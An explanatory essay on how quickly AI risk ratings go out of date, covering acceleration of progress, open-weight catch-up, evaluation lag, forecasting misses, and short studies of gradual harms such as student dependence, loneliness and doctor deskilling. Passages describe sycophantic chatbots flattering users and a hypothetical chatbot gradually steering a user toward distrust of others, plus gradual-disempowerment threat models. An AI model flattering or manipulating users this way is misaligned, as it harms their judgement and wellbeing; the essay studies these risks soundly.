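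How long a rating stays valid depends partly on whether progress jumped once or is now permanently faster. After a single jump, the old reporting interval would suit the new models as well as it suited the old ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump, at Mythos, but argues that the internal models rule it out. Epoch AI found both a jump and faster progress in a longer record. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, and the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, which starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

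### Six weeks or three months

Anthropic's conditions for re-examining its sabotage rating refer to "three months of early-2025 progress". At twice that pace, the same progress takes about six weeks, while Anthropic's full reports come every three to six months. Because a report can appear 30 days after its coverage date, readers may have only about two weeks before the models have improved by that amount.

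The calculation makes four assumptions:

- early 2025 was typical of the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025
- reasoning improves at the same rate as the index
- progress is smooth
- the pace stays where METR measured it.

None of these is certain, but the conclusion survives a lot of error in the pace itself.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Time to make three months' progress | Earlier-period progress in a six-month reporting cycle |
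|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative analysis) | 12 weeks | 7 months |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 9 weeks | 8 months |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 7 weeks | 11 months |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative analysis) | 4½ weeks | 17 months |

The models would change by the stated amount within a three-month cycle even without acceleration. The more progress accelerates, the further they would exceed that amount.

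Smooth progress is the least realistic of the four assumptions. Users and testers see progress in steps, when a company releases a model. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If progress were twice as fast as before, a release after a gap of that length would deliver as much progress as five months did at the earlier pace. Nearly every major release would then meet the condition, and the rating might stay fairly accurate between releases.

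The pace may also change. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' own work about tenfold to double overall progress, because researchers also depend on computing power and the easy ideas run out sooner. If better models then speed up research further, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to measure the pace again before relying on "six weeks" for long, though it doesn't make the extrapolation likely.

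### The same model a year after release

Parts of the chatbot's April assessment went out of date when it gained a web browser in June. Users can also extend a model's abilities without any change by its maker. They can write better instructions, fine-tune the model on a few thousand worked examples, or build a scaffold, which is software that splits a job into steps, passes each one to the model and feeds back the results.

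The score METR publishes for a model depends on the scaffold and text budget used in the test. Before the main test, METR's staff try the model on a small set of tasks, pick a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards, they check whether the text budget was large enough.

More computing power during use is the subtlest of these changes. It allows a model to make repeated attempts, but these help less than they would if each attempt were independent. A model with an independent 50% chance at every attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would raise its success rate from about half the tasks to about two-thirds. Nguyen and Fithian see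 the same pattern across all the models, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs ending in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Six failures don't prove that a task is impossible, though. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail six in a row 94% of the time, but someone who makes a thousand attempts will almost certainly get a success. Making that many attempts is practical if a computer can check each one, as it often can for an attack on software, and it gets easier every year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity for running AI agents grew almost twice as much as raw computing capacity. In another issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.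 The number of attempts that a generous testing budget allowed in April may be within an ordinary customer's budget a year later.

### How long before anyone can have it

If a company's AI model has a dangerous ability, the company can block requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. These measures protect the public only until an open-weight model has the same ability.

Open-weight models take only months to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

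When the makers of a browser fix a flaw, the fix becomes visible before it reaches every user, and an attacker can study it to work out what the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 did this without human help for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 per version.

A hospital might ask in January whether AI-assisted attacks threaten its old software. If a closed model has just gained the ability to mount such an attack and its maker has blocked that use, "low" may be a fair rating for January. By July or August, an open-weight model will probably have caught up. If the hospital needs eight months to replace the software, it has to start when the closed model appears, while the blocks are still working.

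The gaps are averages, and open-weight developers may match benchmark scores sooner than they match the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. The three-month figure is also counted from public release, so a developer that sees a new ability in an unreleased model knows about it earlier and can choose to warn others.

### Tests that fall behind the models

A rating also goes out of date if nobody notices that the model has changed. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses a simulation to estimate how late testers would notice a change when they don't have the resources to run all the tests they need.

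The simulation advances in three-month steps from 2025 to 2030, and AI ability doubles every seven months, following METR's older trend. Bova found in METR's data that a task twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation includes tasks that the model has between a 90% and a 10% chance of completing. Testers with less money drop the hardest tasks first, since those are the most expensive. The simulation then records when testers notice that a model has reached a danger threshold, which Bova sets at tasks that take a human $2^{20}$ seconds, or about twelve days.

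Whether the testers noticed the crossing on time depended on how they turned results into a score. When they fitted a curve, as METR does, they noticed it on time even with large budget cuts. When they used a weighted percentage of tasks solved, which is closer to common practice, they noticed it late and sometimes never. A percentage can't rise much once the hard tasks are missing, while a curve can extend beyond the tasks the testers ran.

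This result is useful, but the simulation favours the better method because Bova generated the models' successes from the same kind of curve that the method fits, with one fixed slope. Nguyen and Fithian worry that tasks of several days may not follow that curve. If they don't, the extrapolation could miss the crossing too. Costs may also be growing faster than Bova assumed. With ability doubling every 129 days, the price of running a task at the edge of a model's ability would rise about sevenfold in a year if computing didn't get cheaper.

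A lag has since occurred outside the simulation. METR warned about the 16-hour limit on 8 May 2026, and its update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. For the six months in between, the best-known measure of AI ability couldn't distinguish between the strongest models. Even when the tasks exist, METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, which is a noticeable part of the six weeks that a rating may last.

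When tests have come too late, companies have sometimes treated a model as dangerous without proof. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by writers of the International AI Safety Report, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards against help with weapons because they could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous.

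### Forecasts that were too slow

If tests arrive late, an assessor could rely on forecasts of what the next models will do, but recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, a specialist who follows the subject full time, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a task-completion time horizon of about 24 hours. The best measured figure at the time was five hours, and Cotra had deliberately allowed for growth a little faster than the long-run trend. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the prediction much too conservative.

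Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he had predicted that the best model would score 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models had reached 94% by September.

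The Forecasting Research Institute's scoring of its 2022 tournament also suggests that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' general skill evidently didn't carry over to predicting the speed of AI progress.

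These misses are correlated, because progress sped up during the period and anyone who had extended the older trend would have forecast too low on nearly every question. In a slowdown, the same people would forecast too high. Still, an assessor who sets a validity period from a forecast has better reason to shorten it than to lengthen it. Todd's result also gives some support to the EU code's practice of asking companies for dates, since company leaders' forecasts came closest.

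### Scores and their effects

Ability measured on benchmarks may far exceed real-world effects, in which case a rating based on actual harm could stay accurate much longer than six weeks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case for this, using figures published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, benchmarks imply that a given model can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. For the best models on 1 September, Naam's benchmark-based figure is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes. The internal figure also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

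Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was made. The 26.7-hour figure is itself extrapolated from scores on the Epoch index. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as asked, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks of some length were impossible, no model could reach 80% at that length. But these problems seem unlikely to account for a factor of 33, and METR's own evidence points in the same direction as the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports results on two of the open-ended tasks in the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

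Experiments with programmers are harder to interpret. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. When some of the same developers took part in a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI saved them 18% of their time, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. For newly recruited developers, the estimated saving was 4%, and the true figure could easily be zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments with AI agents, but it expects overall progress to lag behind those counts.

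How reassuring this is depends on the harm. A company that hands its accounts to an AI agent needs it to work nearly every time, so the 12-minute figure is probably the better guide to accidents or job losses of that sort. An attacker can fail ninety-nine times and use the hundredth attempt. The Firefox test is closer to the attacker's situation than to a day's work at OpenAI. Even so, cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Claude Fable 5, according to the Epoch data that Stewart cites. The data cover only a few months, and attacks can go unnoticed for longer, but they are evidence that a new ability doesn't immediately lead to damage.

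Wider use of AI can make a rating obsolete even when no model has changed, because harms such as pupils' dependence on a chatbot grow with the number of people who use it and the hours they spend on it. Stewart also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. If twice as many children use last year's model every day, the company has to redo its rating for dependence, even if every benchmark score is the same.

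## What studies of gradual harm can and cannot detect

To rate pupils' dependence on a chatbot, a company needs evidence of what regular use does to people, and every study of this has its own time horizon. A study that follows users for four weeks has a consequence window of four weeks. If it finds no harm, that result doesn't support a rating of "low" for the next ten years, because nobody in the study used the chatbot for longer than a month. Most experiments on the slow effects of AI last weeks or months, while theories about where those effects lead cover decades.

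### How small harms could add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an extremely capable system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the accumulative route, many less severe disruptions weaken society over years until a fairly modest shock makes it collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals routinely break into household devices. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hampers every effort to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

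The collapse in this story is sudden, but fragility builds up beforehand. Fragility is harder to measure than harm, and an assessor who counted losses in 2039 might have found each of them tolerable. Kasirzadeh also draws the path to collapse as a zigzag with partial recoveries, so a study conducted during a recovery would show improvement. The drawing's time axis has no units because nobody knows how long such a process would take.

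*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence over economies and governments without a final shock. In its account, these institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on people's work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the dependence ends. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has much less reason to represent its citizens.

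*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could disappear but doubts that everyone would lose power, because people would still own the capital and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Unless the systems worked against their owners, a few people would more likely become extremely powerful. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Average income can't show whether everyone is losing power or a few people are gaining it, so a study would also have to track who owns the capital and who makes the decisions.

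Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both theories for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out protest, political conflict and other reactions that could slow or reverse the process. This criticism mostly holds. It is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, but the resistance in that example leads only to more surveillance.

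*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies the idea to a single user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is kind, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would approve them all. Over many conversations, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider others. Li and colleagues have not observed this, but present it as a possibility to investigate. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for the general mistake, in which a company tests a sample of answers, finds none unacceptable, and concludes that years of use are safe. Saeri and colleagues likewise warn that their severity scale may suit gradual harms poorly.

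### How long a study has to be

A short study can miss a slow harm even if the researchers do everything right. Suppose that using a chatbot makes people lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation each year. (The standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another.) Researchers compare users with an equally large group of non-users. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, they need about

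$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group, where $d$ is the difference between the groups at the end of the study, in standard deviations.

| Length of study | Difference by the end | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 0.008 | 530,000 |
| Three months | 0.025 | 50,000 |
| One year | 0.1 | 3,100 |
| Three years | 0.3 | 350 |
| Five years | 0.5 | 130 |

If the harm grows steadily, doubling the length of the study cuts the number of people needed to a quarter. Researchers can reduce that number further by measuring everyone's loneliness at the start, but the effect of doubling the length stays the same. If the harm begins only in the second year of use, no four-week study will find it, however many people take part.

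### Six hours of mathematics

One of the shortest experiments, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), found one of the clearest harms. It studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils practising mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and consisted of four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

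Some pupils practised with their textbooks and notes. Others had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", whose instructions were meant to protect learning. Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers then took the AI away, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this loss.

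Bastani and colleagues would have reported a large benefit if they had looked only at the pupils' practice grades. They found the harm because they kept following the pupils after the exposure ended. Even this small extension of the consequence window reversed the result.

The result might reverse again in a study lasting several years. After a bad exam or two, pupils might stop using the chatbot to get answers and start asking it for explanations. Or they might begin each new topic without having learned the previous one, and the gap would widen every term. A study of six hours of practice can't show which is more likely.

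*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer uses of AI. This is mild evidence against an effect that grows with time. But a meta-analysis can't detect effects that take longer to appear than its longest study lasted, and it may miss a modest trend if the studies differ in many other ways.

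### A week or a month with a companion

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after every session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, probably because of the repeated daily format, but the chatbot group was significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days.

This benefit is real, but it was measured just after the conversation. A nightly glass of wine might show the same short-term benefit. The researchers also excluded anyone who did not complete all seven days. Over a year, the relief could wear off, or it could give people the confidence to see more of their friends.

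Li and colleagues cite a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with sycophantic chatbots, which agree with users too readily. Repeated conversations with these chatbots affected how people sought advice and left people less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. A longer experiment might have shown people getting bored with the flattery in the fourth week, or seeing less of their friends by the fourth month.

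*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also covered three weeks. The researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, they checked who was still using the chatbot or playing the games. More studies should include this kind of check, because dependence can build up only in people who keep using a chatbot without being asked to.

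The largest of these trials lasted four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person a way of talking to the chatbot and a kind of conversation. Li and colleagues report that, in the updated version of the study, none of these conditions had a significant effect on the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

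The result is less reassuring than it sounds. Fang and colleagues compared some kinds of chatbot use with others, which can't show whether a month with any chatbot is better or worse than a month without one. The trial was also too small to reliably detect slight harms. By the formula above, a trial of 981 people in two equal groups would reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. A harm that grew by a tenth of a standard deviation a year would take about 21 months to become that large. The actual trial split people into more than two groups, so some of its comparisons were even less sensitive.

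A longer trial might find a harm where this one found none. It might also show that the heavy users were having temporary difficulties and later recovered. Or the average change might stay at zero while some people got better and others got worse. Li and colleagues describe a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with higher well-being for some, lower well-being for others, and little difference for the rest.

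### Doctors after AI

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. If endoscopists come to rely on the marks, they may miss more adenomas when the AI is off.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres by comparing examinations without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with examinations without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study as the only direct evidence of deskilling that its search found.

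Three months is a short time to lose a fifth of a skill that takes years to acquire, and AI may not be the only cause. The study did not randomise the before and after periods, so differences in patients or season may have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

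A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) collected data from November 2021 to June 2025 and reported the results in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate without needing a laboratory test.

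| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This means a starting rate of 28.3% could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%. The Polish study's odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The two intervals overlap, so the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

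The Polish and Norwegian studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI at centres that had just adopted it, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The experienced Norwegian doctors hadn't found more polyps with AI, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Other results have also been encouraging. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal".

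On balance, the Norwegian trial is better evidence because it followed each doctor through all three phases and lasted longer. Its results make a rapid, general loss of skill less likely. Both studies would probably have missed a smaller loss, or one that appears only after five or ten years of daily use. A longer study in Poland could also have shown that the doctors recovered once they got used to switching between the two ways of working.

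### Jobs and pay

The loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would probably appear first in data on employment and pay. Payroll records can show within months whether employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. They are much less useful for finding out why, because higher interest rates or a slump in one industry also reduce hiring, and new workers tend to be affected first.

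Employers may also cut hiring before AI can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies stop training people for tasks they expect AI to take over, and people stop learning them. A fall in junior hiring could therefore reflect what managers expect of AI more than what it can do. Hiring could recover within a few years if the managers are wrong, and a longer study would show that the fall was temporary. If they are right, or never correct the mistake, hiring fewer juniors leads to a shortage of experienced staff ten or fifteen years later.

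Total pay can rise for years while workers' share of the economy falls, so a study that tracks only pay can miss the decline. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Suppose this share falls steadily to 50% over ten years while the economy grows by 5% a year. Total pay would rise every year, and would be up 17% after five years and 36% after ten, even though workers' share had shrunk by a sixth. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment, and warns that growth could mask it. Whether it would be a harm depends on who receives the rest of the income and what they do with it, which payroll data don't cover.

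### Why long studies are hard to run

A five-year study needs far fewer people than a four-week one, so researchers have a good reason to wait. The first difficulty with waiting is that the product changes. Pedersen and colleagues used the same version of the AI software throughout, which kept software changes from affecting the comparison but means that their result describes a version chosen years ago. Publication adds further delay. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the Polish examinations took place between September 2021 and March 2022. The results appeared in August 2025, and ChatGPT had been released in the meantime.

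Results from older models may still be useful. The meta-analysis of university students found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 reasons better than its predecessor. Li and colleagues suggest studying one feature at a time, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. A finding about memory could remain useful after the company has replaced the model several times.

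People who don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. Suppose a trial gives half its pupils a chatbot and asks the other half not to use one, but 60% of the second group use one at home. The difference between the groups shrinks to 40% of the true effect, and the researchers need about six times as many pupils to detect it ($1/0.4^2 = 6.25$). If 90% use one at home, they need a hundred times as many.

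For effects on a whole society, no comparison group exists even at the start, because people who never use AI still look for work in the same labour market and vote in the same elections as everyone else. Kasirzadeh proposes continuous monitoring, in which separate bodies would each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators track risks to the banking system. They could then see when the combined damage was approaching a critical level. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that such monitoring still needs a lot of development, and lists the early warning signs of a critical level as an open question.

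Causes also become harder to separate over time. If a user becomes more isolated, the chatbot may have caused it, the user may have turned to the chatbot because of it, or both. Participants also drop out or take part less, which can change a group's average even if no individual changes. The less experienced Norwegian doctors seem to have improved from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after it. But the two doctors with the lowest rates at the start carried out only 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their starting rate, the group's figure would still have risen to 35.8%. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the improvement almost disappeared. They could do this because Norway already keeps a national register of how well doctors perform these examinations, but no such register exists for friendships or for the ability to write an essay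 unaided.

### Whether people adapt in time

Even a well-measured early harm may be a poor guide to later years, because people react to it. If every semester with GPT Base cut pupils' scores by another 17%, their scores would fall by two-thirds in six semesters ($1 - 0.83^6 = 0.67$). But long before then, teachers would change the homework, parents would complain, and the school would probably switch to something like GPT Tutor.

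*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same case for society as a whole. A slow process gives people time to understand it, and they will be able to respond much better once it has begun, perhaps with help from powerful AI. The more people it threatens, the stronger their reasons to stop it. The essay therefore suggests leaving much of the work until later and focusing for now on faster dangers, which may allow no second chance.

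There is some evidence that people can adapt quickly to a harm they notice. Bastani and colleagues removed most of a chatbot's harm to learning with a simple change to its instructions. But they knew a remedy was needed because they had tested the pupils without AI. A teacher who looked only at practice grades would have seen a 48% improvement and had no reason to change anything.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a reason to doubt that people will remain able to respond. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, so opponents may lose influence even as their case gets stronger. In the simpler case of pupils' accumulating dependence, the last chance to act also came years before the serious harm.

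Jedlička expects people to react to the prospect of harm from AI, which makes a smooth decline unlikely, but doesn't expect the reaction to be harmless. Customers who think a bank will fail can bring down even a sound one by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom may cause serious conflict before it does either. An assessor who extends today's trends may therefore overstate the decline in year twenty and miss unrest that starts as early as year three.

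The warning against extrapolation also applies to reassuring results. A company that cites a four-week trial as evidence of low risk over ten years is extrapolating from less than 1% of that period.

The argument that people will adapt is most convincing where they discover harm soon and can repair it. A pupil who has failed to learn one topic can study it again next term, and an experienced doctor whose attention has slipped can still draw on years of training. The doctors in the Polish study were all experienced, and the Norwegian trial accepted only people who had already done at least 100 examinations, so neither provides much evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the beginning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied this group in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that training with AI improved the quality of later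 examinations, but they had only six doctors to compare. If a larger and longer study finds the opposite, many of the doctors who could teach others to work without AI may already have retired.

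## Fixed horizons in climate accounting and nuclear-waste rules

A company has to decide how many years of harm from its chatbot to count, even though it may never get a study long enough to show what the chatbot does to people over twenty years. Officials have faced the same decision over greenhouse gases and nuclear waste. Their rules set a horizon of 100 years for the gases and, at first, 10,000 years for the waste. People have argued about both numbers for decades, so the reasons for and against them are on record.

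### Comparing methane with carbon dioxide

Tonne for tonne, methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, but most of it breaks down within a couple of decades, while some carbon dioxide stays in the air for many centuries. A government that wants to limit warming cheaply needs some way to compare them. The usual one is the global warming potential, which divides the heat that a tonne of one gas traps by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps, both added up over a horizon of $H$ years:

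$$\text{GWP}(H) = \frac{\int_0^H F_{\text{gas}}(t)\,dt}{\int_0^H F_{\text{CO}_2}(t)\,dt}.$$

Here $F(t)$ is the extra heat trapped $t$ years after the release. Every year up to $H$ has equal weight, and later years have zero weight. $H$ is therefore a consequence window, which sets how long to follow the effects of a release that happens all at once.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, compares the warming from greenhouse gases with that from the same mass of carbon dioxide over three horizons in its *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021). For methane from fossil sources, such as a leaking gas pipe, the ratio is about 83 over 20 years, 30 over 100 years and 10 over 500 years.

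Methane's global warming potential falls over longer horizons because the gas has a lifetime of only about 12 years. It does roughly 81% of its warming in the first 20 years ($1 - e^{-20/12}$), so extending the horizon to 100 years adds less than a quarter to methane's total warming. The carbon dioxide warming it is divided by grows nearly fourfold, because about two-fifths of the carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century. Nitrous oxide, which lasts for about 109 years, has the same value, 273, over both 20 and 100 years. The choice of horizon matters most when the things being compared have very different lifetimes.

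Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. The first would stop a leak of 1,000 tonnes of methane, and the second would prevent 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

| Horizon | Methane project, in tonnes of carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide project | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 83,000 | 50,000 | Methane |
| 100 years | 30,000 | 50,000 | Carbon dioxide |
| 500 years | 10,000 | 50,000 | Carbon dioxide |

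The ranking reverses, as it did for the chatbot company's three risks, but here nobody is uncertain about how the danger will grow. Two officials could agree on all the physics and still choose different projects, because one cares more about the next few decades.

The horizon also affects how much different emitters pay. Methane from living sources, such as cattle, has a global warming potential (GWP) of 27 over 100 years, slightly lower than that of fossil methane, and about 81 over 20 years. A farm whose cattle emit 100 tonnes of methane a year would pay a carbon tax on 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the 100-year horizon and about 8,100 tonnes under the 20-year horizon. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* helps readers choose among the published values.

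### How 100 years became the standard

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC listed global warming potentials over 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion and gave none of them special significance. Governments then used the 100-year values under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. HPAC's *Greenhouse Gas Emission Metrics Need Tighter Timeline* (2022), a column in a trade magazine for heating and cooling engineers, still calls 100 years the protocol's time horizon. Most governments and companies now report their emissions using the 100-year values.

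The IPCC's later justifications are mostly for having a common scale. In 2007 it acknowledged many shortcomings in the 100-year value but recommended it for long-lived gases, because a policy covering several gases is better than one covering only carbon dioxide. That is a good argument for some exchange rate between gases, but it supports a 50-year or 200-year horizon equally well. In 2013 the IPCC published values for 20 and 100 years and didn't recommend either.

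With the number unchanged, the calculation stays simple and a country can compare this year's total with its total from twenty years ago. But once a number is built into every reporting form, few people who fill in the forms will know that someone chose it. Some of the periods in AI assessments could become defaults in the same way. Anthropic's six-month interval, for example, began as a decision about how long staff needed to run tests well.

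A single exchange rate also treats old and new sources alike. The farming news site Agriland quotes the IPCC's conclusion that the 100-year value overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four over 20 years, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five over the 20 years after it appears. A herd that has been the same size for decades mostly replaces methane that is breaking down, so the amount in the air stays about level, while a new herd adds to it. Pupils' dependence on a chatbot follows the same pattern, because as total dependence grows, relearning offsets more of the dependence added each year.

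*Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* proposes that governments and companies keep their combined totals but also state how much comes from gases that last about a century or longer and how much from short-lived ones. A reader who disagreed with the 100-year horizon could then apply another one, which is impossible with the combined total alone.

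### Discounting as a gradual cut-off

Economists usually give later effects less and less weight, instead of counting them fully until some year and then ignoring them. With a discount rate $r$, damage of size $D$ in year $t$ counts today as

$$\frac{D}{(1+r)^t}.$$

There are several reasons to discount future harms. People in the future will probably be richer, so losing a given sum will hurt them less. Money invested now can grow and pay for repairs later. A catastrophe might also prevent those people from ever existing. Many economists also discount for impatience alone, which philosophers have long criticised as a reason to give other people's suffering less weight.

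Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, estimated the discount rate that would justify using methane's 100-year global warming potential (GWP). They compared the discounted economic damage from a release of methane with that from a release of carbon dioxide, and found the rate at which the ratio of the two matched the 100-year GWP. Their main estimate was 3.3% a year, and the middle half of their results fell between 2.7% and 4.1%. Other modelling, which doesn't assume that damage rises in a straight line with temperature, gives about 3% for the 100-year horizon and 7% or more for the 20-year one.

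The 100-year horizon corresponds to a discount rate of 3.3%, close to the rate of around 3% that economists often use for climate damage, although governments didn't choose the horizon for that reason. A lower rate would justify a longer horizon, and anyone who prefers 20 years should be willing to defend a rate of 7%. A billion dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $39 million today at 3.3% and about $1.2 million at 7%.

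The two methods still treat individual years very differently.

| Year of the damage | Weight with a 100-year cut-off | Weight at 3.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 72% |
| 50 | 100% | 20% |
| 99 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 101 | 0 | 3.8% |
| 200 | 0 | 0.2% |

A 100-year cut-off and a 3.3% discount rate give methane the same value relative to carbon dioxide because the differences between the two methods happen to cancel out for those gases. The matching rate would be different for a harm spread differently over time. For example, a permanent harm that does the same damage every year counts as $H$ years of damage under a cut-off at $H$ years, and as $1/r$ years of damage under discounting at rate $r$, so a 100-year cut-off matches a rate of 1%.

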